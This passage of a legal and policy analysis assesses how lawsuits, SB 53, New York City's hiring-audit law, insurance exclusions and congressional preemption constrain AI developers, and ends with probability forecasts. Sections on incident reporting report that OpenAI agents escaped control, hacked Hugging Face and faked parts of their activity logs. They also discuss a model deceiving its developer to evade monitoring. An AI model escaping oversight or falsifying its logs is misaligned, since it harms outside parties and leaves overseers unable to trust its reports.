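Some large harms affect so many people, or affect them so indirectly, that nobody can recover much. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts that blamed social media companies for harm to children's mental health (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). Courts also generally deny compensation for purely financial losses. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover in negligence for customers they lost after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Under the same rule, if an AI agent disabled a payment network for a week, thousands of shops could lose sales and have no negligence claim.

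Victims may also be unable to identify the responsible company, for example if criminals use a model to write malicious software and then delete their records. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women injured by a drug sue several manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills their mothers took, and divided liability by market share. But the pills were identical, whereas AI models differ in their safeguards, and a developer with good safeguards would object to paying for harm caused by a careless competitor's model.

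Even successful suits take years. More than six years passed between the Tesla crash and the verdict. Almost 3,000 social media cases are pending in the coordinated California litigation, and the next round of trials, set for March 2027, involves three of them (Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*). Trying every case would be impractical, so courts use a few test trials to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. One large verdict can therefore affect thousands of settlements. But as in the state suits against OpenAI, the company may have replaced the disputed chatbot long before a verdict.

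A court can sometimes order a defendant to stop before anyone suffers harm, but the plaintiff usually has to show that a specific injury is imminent. A near miss that injures nobody normally doesn't support a claim for damages, and the company may be the only one that knows about it. Weil's method also needs an injured plaintiff, so it would do nothing about a flaw whose first accident is catastrophic. Incident reporting duties such as those in SB 53 apply earlier, and the reports could later help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew of the danger.

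## Whether the rules change what companies do

Few AI-specific rules have applied long enough for anyone to measure their effect on companies. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, is an exception. The city enacted it in 2021 and delayed it twice. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency in charge, the law took effect on January 1, 2023, but enforcement began only on July 5.

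### Hiring audits in New York City

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race every year. It must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 a day. The law sets no limit on the disparity. An employer whose tool passes women at half the rate of men complies if it posts the summary and gives notice, although it may be violating Title VII.

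For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these documents in October and November 2023. They searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, drawn largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results and writing to employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice, including 11 with both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

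A missing notice need not mean a breach. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. An employer might also use no such tool, still be looking for an auditor, or send its notice only to people who apply, which the students did not do. Less innocent explanations include an employer commissioning an audit and hiding the results. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

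The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers used covered tools, which nobody outside the companies knows. The 14 posted audits would mean that about 18 percent complied with the audit duty if 80 employers used such tools, but about 88 percent if only 16 did.

Some effects of the law also look like noncompliance to outsiders. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs because of the law. That employer had changed its conduct more than one that merely posted an audit, but a search of its website would find no audit.

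The posted audits were suspiciously favorable, with only 9 of the 386 reported ratios falling below the 80 percent rule of thumb for disparate impact. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These clients had a financial reason to withhold the results, because the penalty for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could help plaintiffs in a much larger discrimination suit.

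An employer that posts an audit in the form New York prescribes almost certainly does so because of the law, so the study is good evidence of a small effect on disclosure. It cannot show whether hiring became fairer, because it has no hiring data from before the law or from a comparable city without such a law. The number of audits found also depends on how thoroughly people search. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding results from five companies, while Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers a month earlier.

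In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Because complaints could fail to reach the department, the two it received in two years are poor evidence that employers were complying.

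State auditors rechecked 32 employers at which the department had found only one problem, and they found possible violations that it had missed. But those employers came from lists of companies that had already published audits, so the recheck did not measure compliance among employers that had published none.

The department denied that there was evidence of widespread noncompliance. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators that doesn't rely on complaints. An employer that posts nothing still faces little risk unless somebody complains.

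### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) identifies twelve developers that published frameworks after the international AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which took place 16 months before Governor Newsom signed the law. Counting the frameworks published today would therefore overstate SB 53's effect, because most of this conduct came before the law.

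The law did prompt some new documents. Anthropic announced a separate compliance framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), 13 days before SB 53 took effect. In the framework, Anthropic promises to justify material changes within 30 days, in words that Zhu found almost identical to the statute's. Anthropic had already been publishing a voluntary safety policy, so the new framework is better evidence that the law changed the company's paperwork than that it changed how the company handles risk.

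Zhu also examined whether developers' commitments stay stable, comparing 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven developers, one commitment at a time. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added 173 new commitments. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that speeds up research to, say, twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new version mentions only "historical rates", yet the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

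SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification. Zhu could compare three revisions from before 2026 with the company's own explanation, which did not clearly identify 60 percent of the material changes. In five revisions made after the law took effect, 67 percent of material changes were not clearly identified. Of the changes to existing commitments, 78 percent weakened them in the first period and 72 percent in the second.

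Neither shift is strong evidence of the law's effect. The later group includes Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver, none of which appears in the earlier one, so the mix of companies changed along with the law. Developers could also have loosened their frameworks in 2025 because they expected the law to make them binding. Zhu relied on AI models to check his coding, and no second person coded the changes independently.

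It is also easier to verify that a company has published a framework than that it has followed one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). California does not appear to have brought a case. Ambiguous wording makes a violation harder to prove, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

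### Incident reports that outsiders cannot count

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and requires large developers to regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The office must publish anonymized totals every year from January 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether developers are reporting few incidents because few occur or because they are ignoring the law. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

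A state official told the same hearing that the attack on Hugging Face that summer did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

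They considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They also thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Mission Local reports that a later outside investigation found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception easier to establish but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk.

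OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face reported the breach. It invited the outside investigators but limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. Voluntary disclosure produced information that SB 53 had not, but OpenAI set the limits of that disclosure. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

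The escape of OpenAI's agents seems to have changed the company's behavior more than SB 53 had. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules because of the escape and has asked California to strengthen the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

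In *Trust but Verify*, a review published in November 2026, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues treat basic choices about SB 53 as still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Eight days later, the Governor of California announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

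### Chatbots for teenagers

Companies accused of harming teenagers through chatbots have changed their products while the suits were pending, and that timing narrows down what could have caused the changes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies over her son's suicide |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces better detection of harmful content |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
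| August 26, 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 11, 2025 | The FTC demands information from seven chatbot companies |
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 13, 2025 | Newsom signs a law on companion chatbots |
| October 28, 2025 | Two senators announce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for minors |
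| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI's deadline for the ban |

Character.AI made its first changes within two months of Garcia's suit, but they did not restrict minors' access, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. The ban for minors came ten months later and was expected to drive away about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A company would not normally give up 2 million users without outside pressure.

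It is harder to tell which pressure mattered most. The Senate bill most closely matched what Character.AI did, but the senators announced it only a day earlier, so it probably affected the timing at most. California's law required chatbots to identify themselves as AI and added protections for minors, but did not ban minors from using them. The suits had been going on for a year and exposed the company to possible damages. They also helped create the other pressures, because they drew press coverage and Garcia campaigned for the California bill.

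In its own explanation, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Futurism points out that it did not mention the lawsuits. This omission is only weak evidence that the suits played no part, since a defendant has good reason not to link a safety change to a pending claim.

OpenAI introduced its parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued and after the FTC had begun its inquiry in the interim, but it may have started work on them before either event. It released its stronger teen version in August 2026, two months after Florida sued and two months before eight more states did. Florida's suit could have influenced that release, but the later suits could not have unless OpenAI expected them.

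Meta introduced controls that let parents block their children's chats with AI characters after Reuters reported on internal rules permitting "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (Fortune, 2025). Publicity may therefore be enough to produce such a change, although Meta was also defending itself against the states' 2023 suits over its social networks.

An announced restriction does not always keep teenagers out. Character.AI planned to estimate users' ages from their conversations and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the process. While the company was still working on the ban, a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that users could easily enter a false age. Measuring the ban's effect would require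 knowing how many minors still used the app afterward and how many had moved to a competitor.

The causal link is much clearer when a settlement specifies the new conduct. SafeRent, for example, would have had no obligation to get outside validation for its scores of voucher holders if renters had not sued. But companies choose which cases to settle, so these examples do not show how the threat of a suit affects companies that nobody has sued.

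### What insurers expect

Insurers have a financial reason to predict claims accurately, and some have started to exclude AI from general liability policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only that last category, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors.

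The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A retailer that has never built a model could therefore lose coverage for a customer's injury if its chatbot's advice caused it.

These exclusions mainly concern claims under general law, such as negligence, product liability and defamation. Policyholder Pulse lists the Workday suit among the cases that help explain why insurers want the exclusions. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related lawsuits increased by 978 percent from 2021 to 2025, and by 137 percent in 2025 alone, according to Insurance Journal. The increase does not show that each use of AI became riskier, because the total includes patent and copyright cases and companies also used far more AI in 2025.

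An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects many claims or because it has too little data to set a price, so an exclusion alone doesn't show that the insurer expects large losses. Jones Day (2026) expects the exclusion forms to spread because insurers rely heavily on ISO wording, but a Verisk vice president who helped write them told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were using them. Some insurers may avoid the forms because customers would object, or may charge more for coverage instead of excluding the risk.

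Losing insurance coverage could change a company's behavior even if no court rules against it. Suppose a company faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim, and a testing program that costs $60,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. Testing would reduce the expected loss by $80,000 a year. If a policy covers the claim at a fixed premium, most of that saving goes to the insurer, so the company has little reason to pay for testing. Without coverage, testing saves the company an average of $20,000 a year after its cost, provided the company has enough assets to pay the claim.

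Insurers can also encourage testing by selling coverage for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that the start-up Armilla, working with the Lloyd's insurance market, has introduced a policy specifically for AI risks. An insurer offering such a policy can ask for test results before setting the premium and charge more if a company has none.

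## Forecast: which obligations will constrain advanced AI

A forecast of which legal obligations will constrain advanced AI can start with how often governments and courts have reversed each kind of rule.

### Reversals by legal form

The table covers 58 rules from the United States, the European Union and Britain that existed on January 1, 2025. It gives the number that governments or courts had reversed by December 2026, so every rule could have been reversed during the same 23 months.

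| Legal form | AI-specific rules reversed | General duties reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Guidance | 8 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| Regulation | No examples | 3 of 5 |
| Statute | 7 of 12 | 2 of 16 |
| Court-made law | No examples | 0 of 4 |
| All forms | 16 of 24 (67 percent) | 12 of 34 (35 percent) |

The seven AI statutes that ended or lost substance are Colorado's 2024 act, California's SB 942 and its two election deepfake laws, Utah's disclosure law, the EU AI Act (because of its high-risk duties) and Britain's version of Article 22. The five that lasted are California's AB 2013, New York City's audit law, the EU's own Article 22, Illinois's notice rule for employers and the federal AI in Government Act. The two reversals of general statutes were the EU's postponements of its rules on sustainability reporting and on supply chains. The White House budget office's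 memorandum on government AI counts as kept because its replacement preserved most of the substance.

The two columns differ by 31 percentage points overall, partly because AI rules more often take weak legal forms. If the general duties had the same mix of forms as the AI rules, and each form kept its own rate of reversal, 46 percent of them would have ended instead of 35 percent, and the gap would have been 21 points.

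Age explains another part of the gap. Ten of the 12 AI statutes date from 2020 or later, compared with only five of the 16 general statutes. The EU postponed two of those five, while legislatures and courts left all 11 older general statutes in place. Adjusting for age as well as legal form brings the expected rate for general duties to 56 percent and leaves a gap of about 10 points. Form and age therefore each account for roughly a third of the original gap. The rest could come from naming AI or from something else that sets the AI statutes apart, such as weak political support.

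That last figure is very sensitive to single cases. The remaining gap would be 19 points if the EU had postponed one fewer of the five recent general statutes, and 2 points if it had postponed one more. The rules were also selected for prominence, and being reversed helps make a rule prominent. Eight of the AI reversals followed a single change of president. The count includes Florida's consumer protection statute but not those of other states, and adding them would make general duties look safer. SB 53 came too late to be included. The count gives only modest support for expecting an AI statute to be at somewhat greater risk than a general statute of the same age.

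### From durability to constraint

A simple model of constraint multiplies three probabilities:

P(constrains) = P(in force) × P(covers the conduct) × P(enforced)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, which matters because the conditions are related. For example, a state that has kept its AI law despite federal pressure is probably more willing than most to enforce it.

Suppose that in the summer of 2028 a developer releases a chatbot without a safeguard it had promised in its published safety framework. A user then suffers a serious injury that the safeguard would have prevented. The developer could face both a penalty under SB 53 and a product liability suit. The numbers below are illustrative.

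| | SB 53 | Product liability claim |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Covers the conduct | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Enforced | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Sanction | $1 million | $20 million |
| Expected cost | $112,000 | $1.96 million |

SB 53 is less likely than product liability to be in force in 2028 because Congress may preempt it. If it is in force, it probably covers a developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework, unless the framework's wording is vague. Product liability will almost certainly still exist, but courts may not treat a chatbot as a product. Many injured people also never sue, and those who do must prove causation.

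The two rules are about equally likely to cost the developer something, but the expected cost of the product claim is more than 17 times higher because its sanction is much larger. The size of a sanction therefore needs to be considered separately from its likelihood.

In the model, greater durability would help less than broader coverage for product liability or more likely enforcement for SB 53. Making product liability perfectly durable would raise its chance of constraining the developer from 9.8 to 10 percent, while rulings that doubled the chance of coverage would double its chance of constraining the developer. For SB 53, removing every risk of preemption would raise that chance by a quarter, and doubling the chance of enforcement would double it.

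These figures measure only legal pressure, and a cautious developer may obey a rule that nobody has ever enforced.

### Guidance and the next president

Most of the risk to guidance follows a change of president, so a constant hazard rate forecasts its survival poorly. At the average rate of about 5 percent a month, a document issued today would have a 72 percent chance of disappearing before the next inauguration, on January 20, 2029, even though the administration that issued it will probably still be in office until then.

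A better way to estimate the risk is to multiply the chance that the White House changes party by the chance that the new administration withdraws the document. Suppose the FTC adopts its proposed statement on AI accuracy, the chance of a change of party is 60 percent, and the chance that the new leadership would then withdraw the statement is 85 percent. The chance of withdrawal after a change of party is then 51 percent. A 10 percent chance of withdrawal if the same party stays in power adds 4 points, for a total of 55 percent. Nearly all of that risk falls in the months after the inauguration.

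The same reasoning applies to the AI guidance that the EEOC and the CFPB withdrew. The November 2026 midterm elections did not change who runs those agencies, so the guidance is unlikely to return before 2029 unless Congress requires it.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take control in January. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the result upset Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

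*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the morning after the vote, contains the most confident forecast of new legislation. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill on frontier developers, in the first few months of 2027. He expects the new bill to require testing and approval of the most powerful models and to preempt less state law than the FRONTIER Act would. He also thinks Congress could consider strict liability for developers.

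Hashim's seat estimates favor a bill, but Democrats would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by refusing to end debate. With the 56 seats that Hashim thought Democrats might win, they would need four Republicans. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump also keeps his veto. Overriding it takes 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives. Even with 261 House seats, the top of Hashim's range, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim answers that the defeat may make Trump more willing to sign, and that AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

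Past attempts are a reason not to count on Congress passing AI-specific rules. When Congress considered preemption in the autumn of 2025, LawAI correctly judged that the most likely outcome was no law at all. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes a similar warning from the technology journalist Casey Newton. After 2016, Congress debated social media for years without passing meaningful regulation, which left the platforms mainly to judges and juries. If that happens again, general legal duties will be the main constraint on advanced AI.

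A bargain is possible because each side wants something. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that Congress rarely preempts state law without putting a federal rule in its place, and that major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan. The best time for preemption seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched, which describes state laws on frontier AI fairly well. A Senate draft from September 2026 paired preemption of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

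The main dispute is now between the single federal standard that Trump wants and Representative Trahan's floor preemption, which would let states keep more protective laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

Bracy reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats also gained state governorships, attorney general posts and several legislative chambers. Stalled privacy and AI bills may therefore get another hearing. Bracy also reports that the Trump administration helped stop AI bills in Utah and Florida, and it is unclear whether it will have the same influence in 2027. Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's repealed AI Act, won a seat in the US House.

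### What forecasting platforms add

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms offer a check on individual commentators, but the available numbers on AI law come from small markets or predate the midterms. Manifold's play-money market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38 percent with six traders in November 2025 and 24 percent with 13 traders by March 2026. Even a law that only penalizes states for regulating AI would count as preemption. With a month left and no such law, about 3 percent is now more reasonable.

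Another market, Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, covers California's frontier AI law. It showed 50 percent, but it had only one trader, so the figure is almost uninformative. Its terms are more useful. They count only a federal statute that displaces major provisions of SB 53, not executive orders, agency rules, funding conditions or court decisions.

Small differences in wording can account for large differences between platforms' forecasts. In July 2026, 820 forecasters gave a 21 percent chance on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covered 2026. A month earlier, the real-money market Polymarket had put the chance at 9 percent, as reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Only the Metaculus question included executive orders, so some of the difference may reflect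 the chance that Trump would act without Congress.

### Six forecasts

The probabilities below are judgments that combine the reversal count, the model and the outside forecasts with the details of each case.

| Question | Probability of yes | Condition for yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does Colorado's new act start on time? | 93 percent | SB 26-189 takes legal effect on January 1, 2027, and no statute or court ruling has postponed it |
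| Do the EU's high-risk duties apply in December 2027? | 75 percent | The duties for uses such as hiring and credit apply on December 2, 2027, without another delay |
| Does Congress preempt state frontier laws by the end of 2028? | 25 percent | A federal statute bars California, New York or Illinois from enforcing a stricter duty on frontier developers |
| Does a US court finally hold a chatbot to be a product by the end of 2029? | 40 percent | An appeals court rules that it is one for product liability, or a trial court does so in a judgment that nobody can still appeal |
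| Does SB 53 yield a penalty by the end of 2028? | 30 percent | A court orders a civil penalty under the law, or a developer agrees to pay one |
| Does Title VII keep disparate impact through 2030? | 87 percent | On December 31, 2030, Congress has not repealed the 1991 provision and the Supreme Court has not struck it down for any protected group |

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect in less than a month, before the legislature's next regular session, so a further delay would require a special session or a court ruling. Business groups have asked the attorney general for more time. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least 12 months after he publishes final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), but the October draft kept the January date. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026, *A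 view from DC*) still expected the act to start in January, on the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

Enforcement is much less certain. The attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended because of xAI's suit. There is perhaps a 50 percent chance that the state can enforce every part of the act on its first day. A penalty in 2027 is unlikely because most companies get 60 days to fix a problem.

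The act's coverage is also unsettled. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), the August draft of the rules offered a low and a high threshold for when software "materially influences" a decision. Under the high threshold, an employer whose recruiters read each software score along with several other factors might fall outside the act.

The EU's high-risk duties have an estimated 25 percent chance of being postponed again. That is high for a statute with a date this close, but the EU has already postponed these duties once, days before they were due to apply. Another postponement would require action by the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The first took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose another by about March 27, 2027, though lawmakers could move faster the second time. The Commission could propose one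 if the technical standards are still unfinished, since late standards were the official reason for the first delay. But lawmakers chose a fixed date only this July, and another delay would embarrass those who defended the first as enough.

**Preemption of state frontier laws.** There is perhaps a 40 percent chance that Congress passes a frontier AI statute by the end of 2028. This is well above what forecasters expected for 2026, because Democrats have made AI a priority and the next Congress has two years to act. It is below what Hashim's article suggests, because of the filibuster, the veto and disagreements among Democrats. If one passes, there may be a 60 percent chance that it blocks some stricter state duty, since Trump has to sign it and wants a national standard. Together, these estimates imply about a 24 percent chance of a federal statute that blocks some stricter state duty and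 a 16 percent chance of one that leaves stricter state laws alone. A Democratic president could sign a bill more easily, but not before January 2029.

**Chatbots as products.** Dozens of pending injury suits give courts many opportunities to rule, but the *Garcia* case settled after its early product ruling, and other strong cases will probably settle before an appeal. California's appeals courts can review an important pretrial ruling before a trial, although they usually decline. This forecast concerns whether courts extend the existing duty themselves, so a ruling that some features of a chatbot are products would count as a yes, but a statute that defines chatbots as products would not.

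**A penalty under SB 53** is more likely than in the earlier example of a single breach, because this forecast covers every frontier developer over two years. The law has perhaps a 90 percent chance of surviving long enough for a case. There may be a 65 percent chance that some developer commits a violation the state could prove, and a 50 percent chance that the attorney general then obtains a penalty by the end of 2028. Multiplied together, these give 29 percent. His investigation of OpenAI raises the estimate, and a company might readily agree to pay an amount as small as $1 million. But state officials have already concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, and a settlement could rely on consumer protection law instead.

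The disparate impact duty under Title VII has about an 87 percent chance of surviving through the end of 2030. The chance of repeal by then is around 1 percent. Repeal is very unlikely while Democrats control Congress, and after 2028 supporters of repeal would need the House, the presidency and, in practice, 60 senators. The larger risk, at perhaps 12 percent, is that the Supreme Court strikes down the duty. The administration opposes disparate impact and could support a constitutional challenge, but the Court would need a suitable case and a majority willing to strike down a provision that Congress enacted in 1991.

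Even if the answer to this last question is yes, the duty may not constrain employers, because its enforcement now depends mostly on private plaintiffs. Employers' behavior may depend more on whether the Workday plaintiffs can produce usable data on applicants' ages than on whether the statute survives.

### Duties that apply before harm

The model gives a very different result if nobody is hurt. Suppose a developer's agent escapes a test, enters another company's network and leaves without causing an injury or measurable loss. Nobody has a product liability claim, however durable product liability law is, and the public may never learn of the incident.

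Only AI-specific rules now require frontier developers to report such incidents or test for catastrophic risks in advance. These duties are also more likely to last than the number of reversals suggests. The EU's duties on general-purpose models apply whatever Congress does. In the United States, preemption would probably replace the state duties with federal ones, as the Carnegie Endowment's history implies. There is a more than 95 percent chance that, at the end of 2028, at least one law will require the largest American developers to report serious incidents to a government.

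Requirements for independent testing are less secure. Illinois's frontier law requires a yearly audit by an outside organization, as 葉 notes, but a federal statute could displace that requirement. In September 2025, the forecast on a question listed beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) was a 35 percent chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The midterms and the incidents of 2026 justify raising that to about 45 percent. The estimate is higher than the 40 percent chance of a frontier statute because an executive order would also count.

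Coverage is the main weakness of the existing reporting duties. For the escaped agent, SB 53 might have an 80 percent chance of being in force, a 20 percent chance of covering the incident and a 20 percent chance of being enforced if the developer stays silent. Together, these give about a 3 percent chance of a penalty. An amendment requiring reports of any unauthorized access to outside systems could raise the chance of coverage to 80 percent and the chance of a penalty to about 13 percent. Even then, the expected penalty would be only $128,000. A developer that wanted to hide a damaging incident might accept that risk, so the duty would also need larger penalties or an outside auditor with access to the developer's logs.
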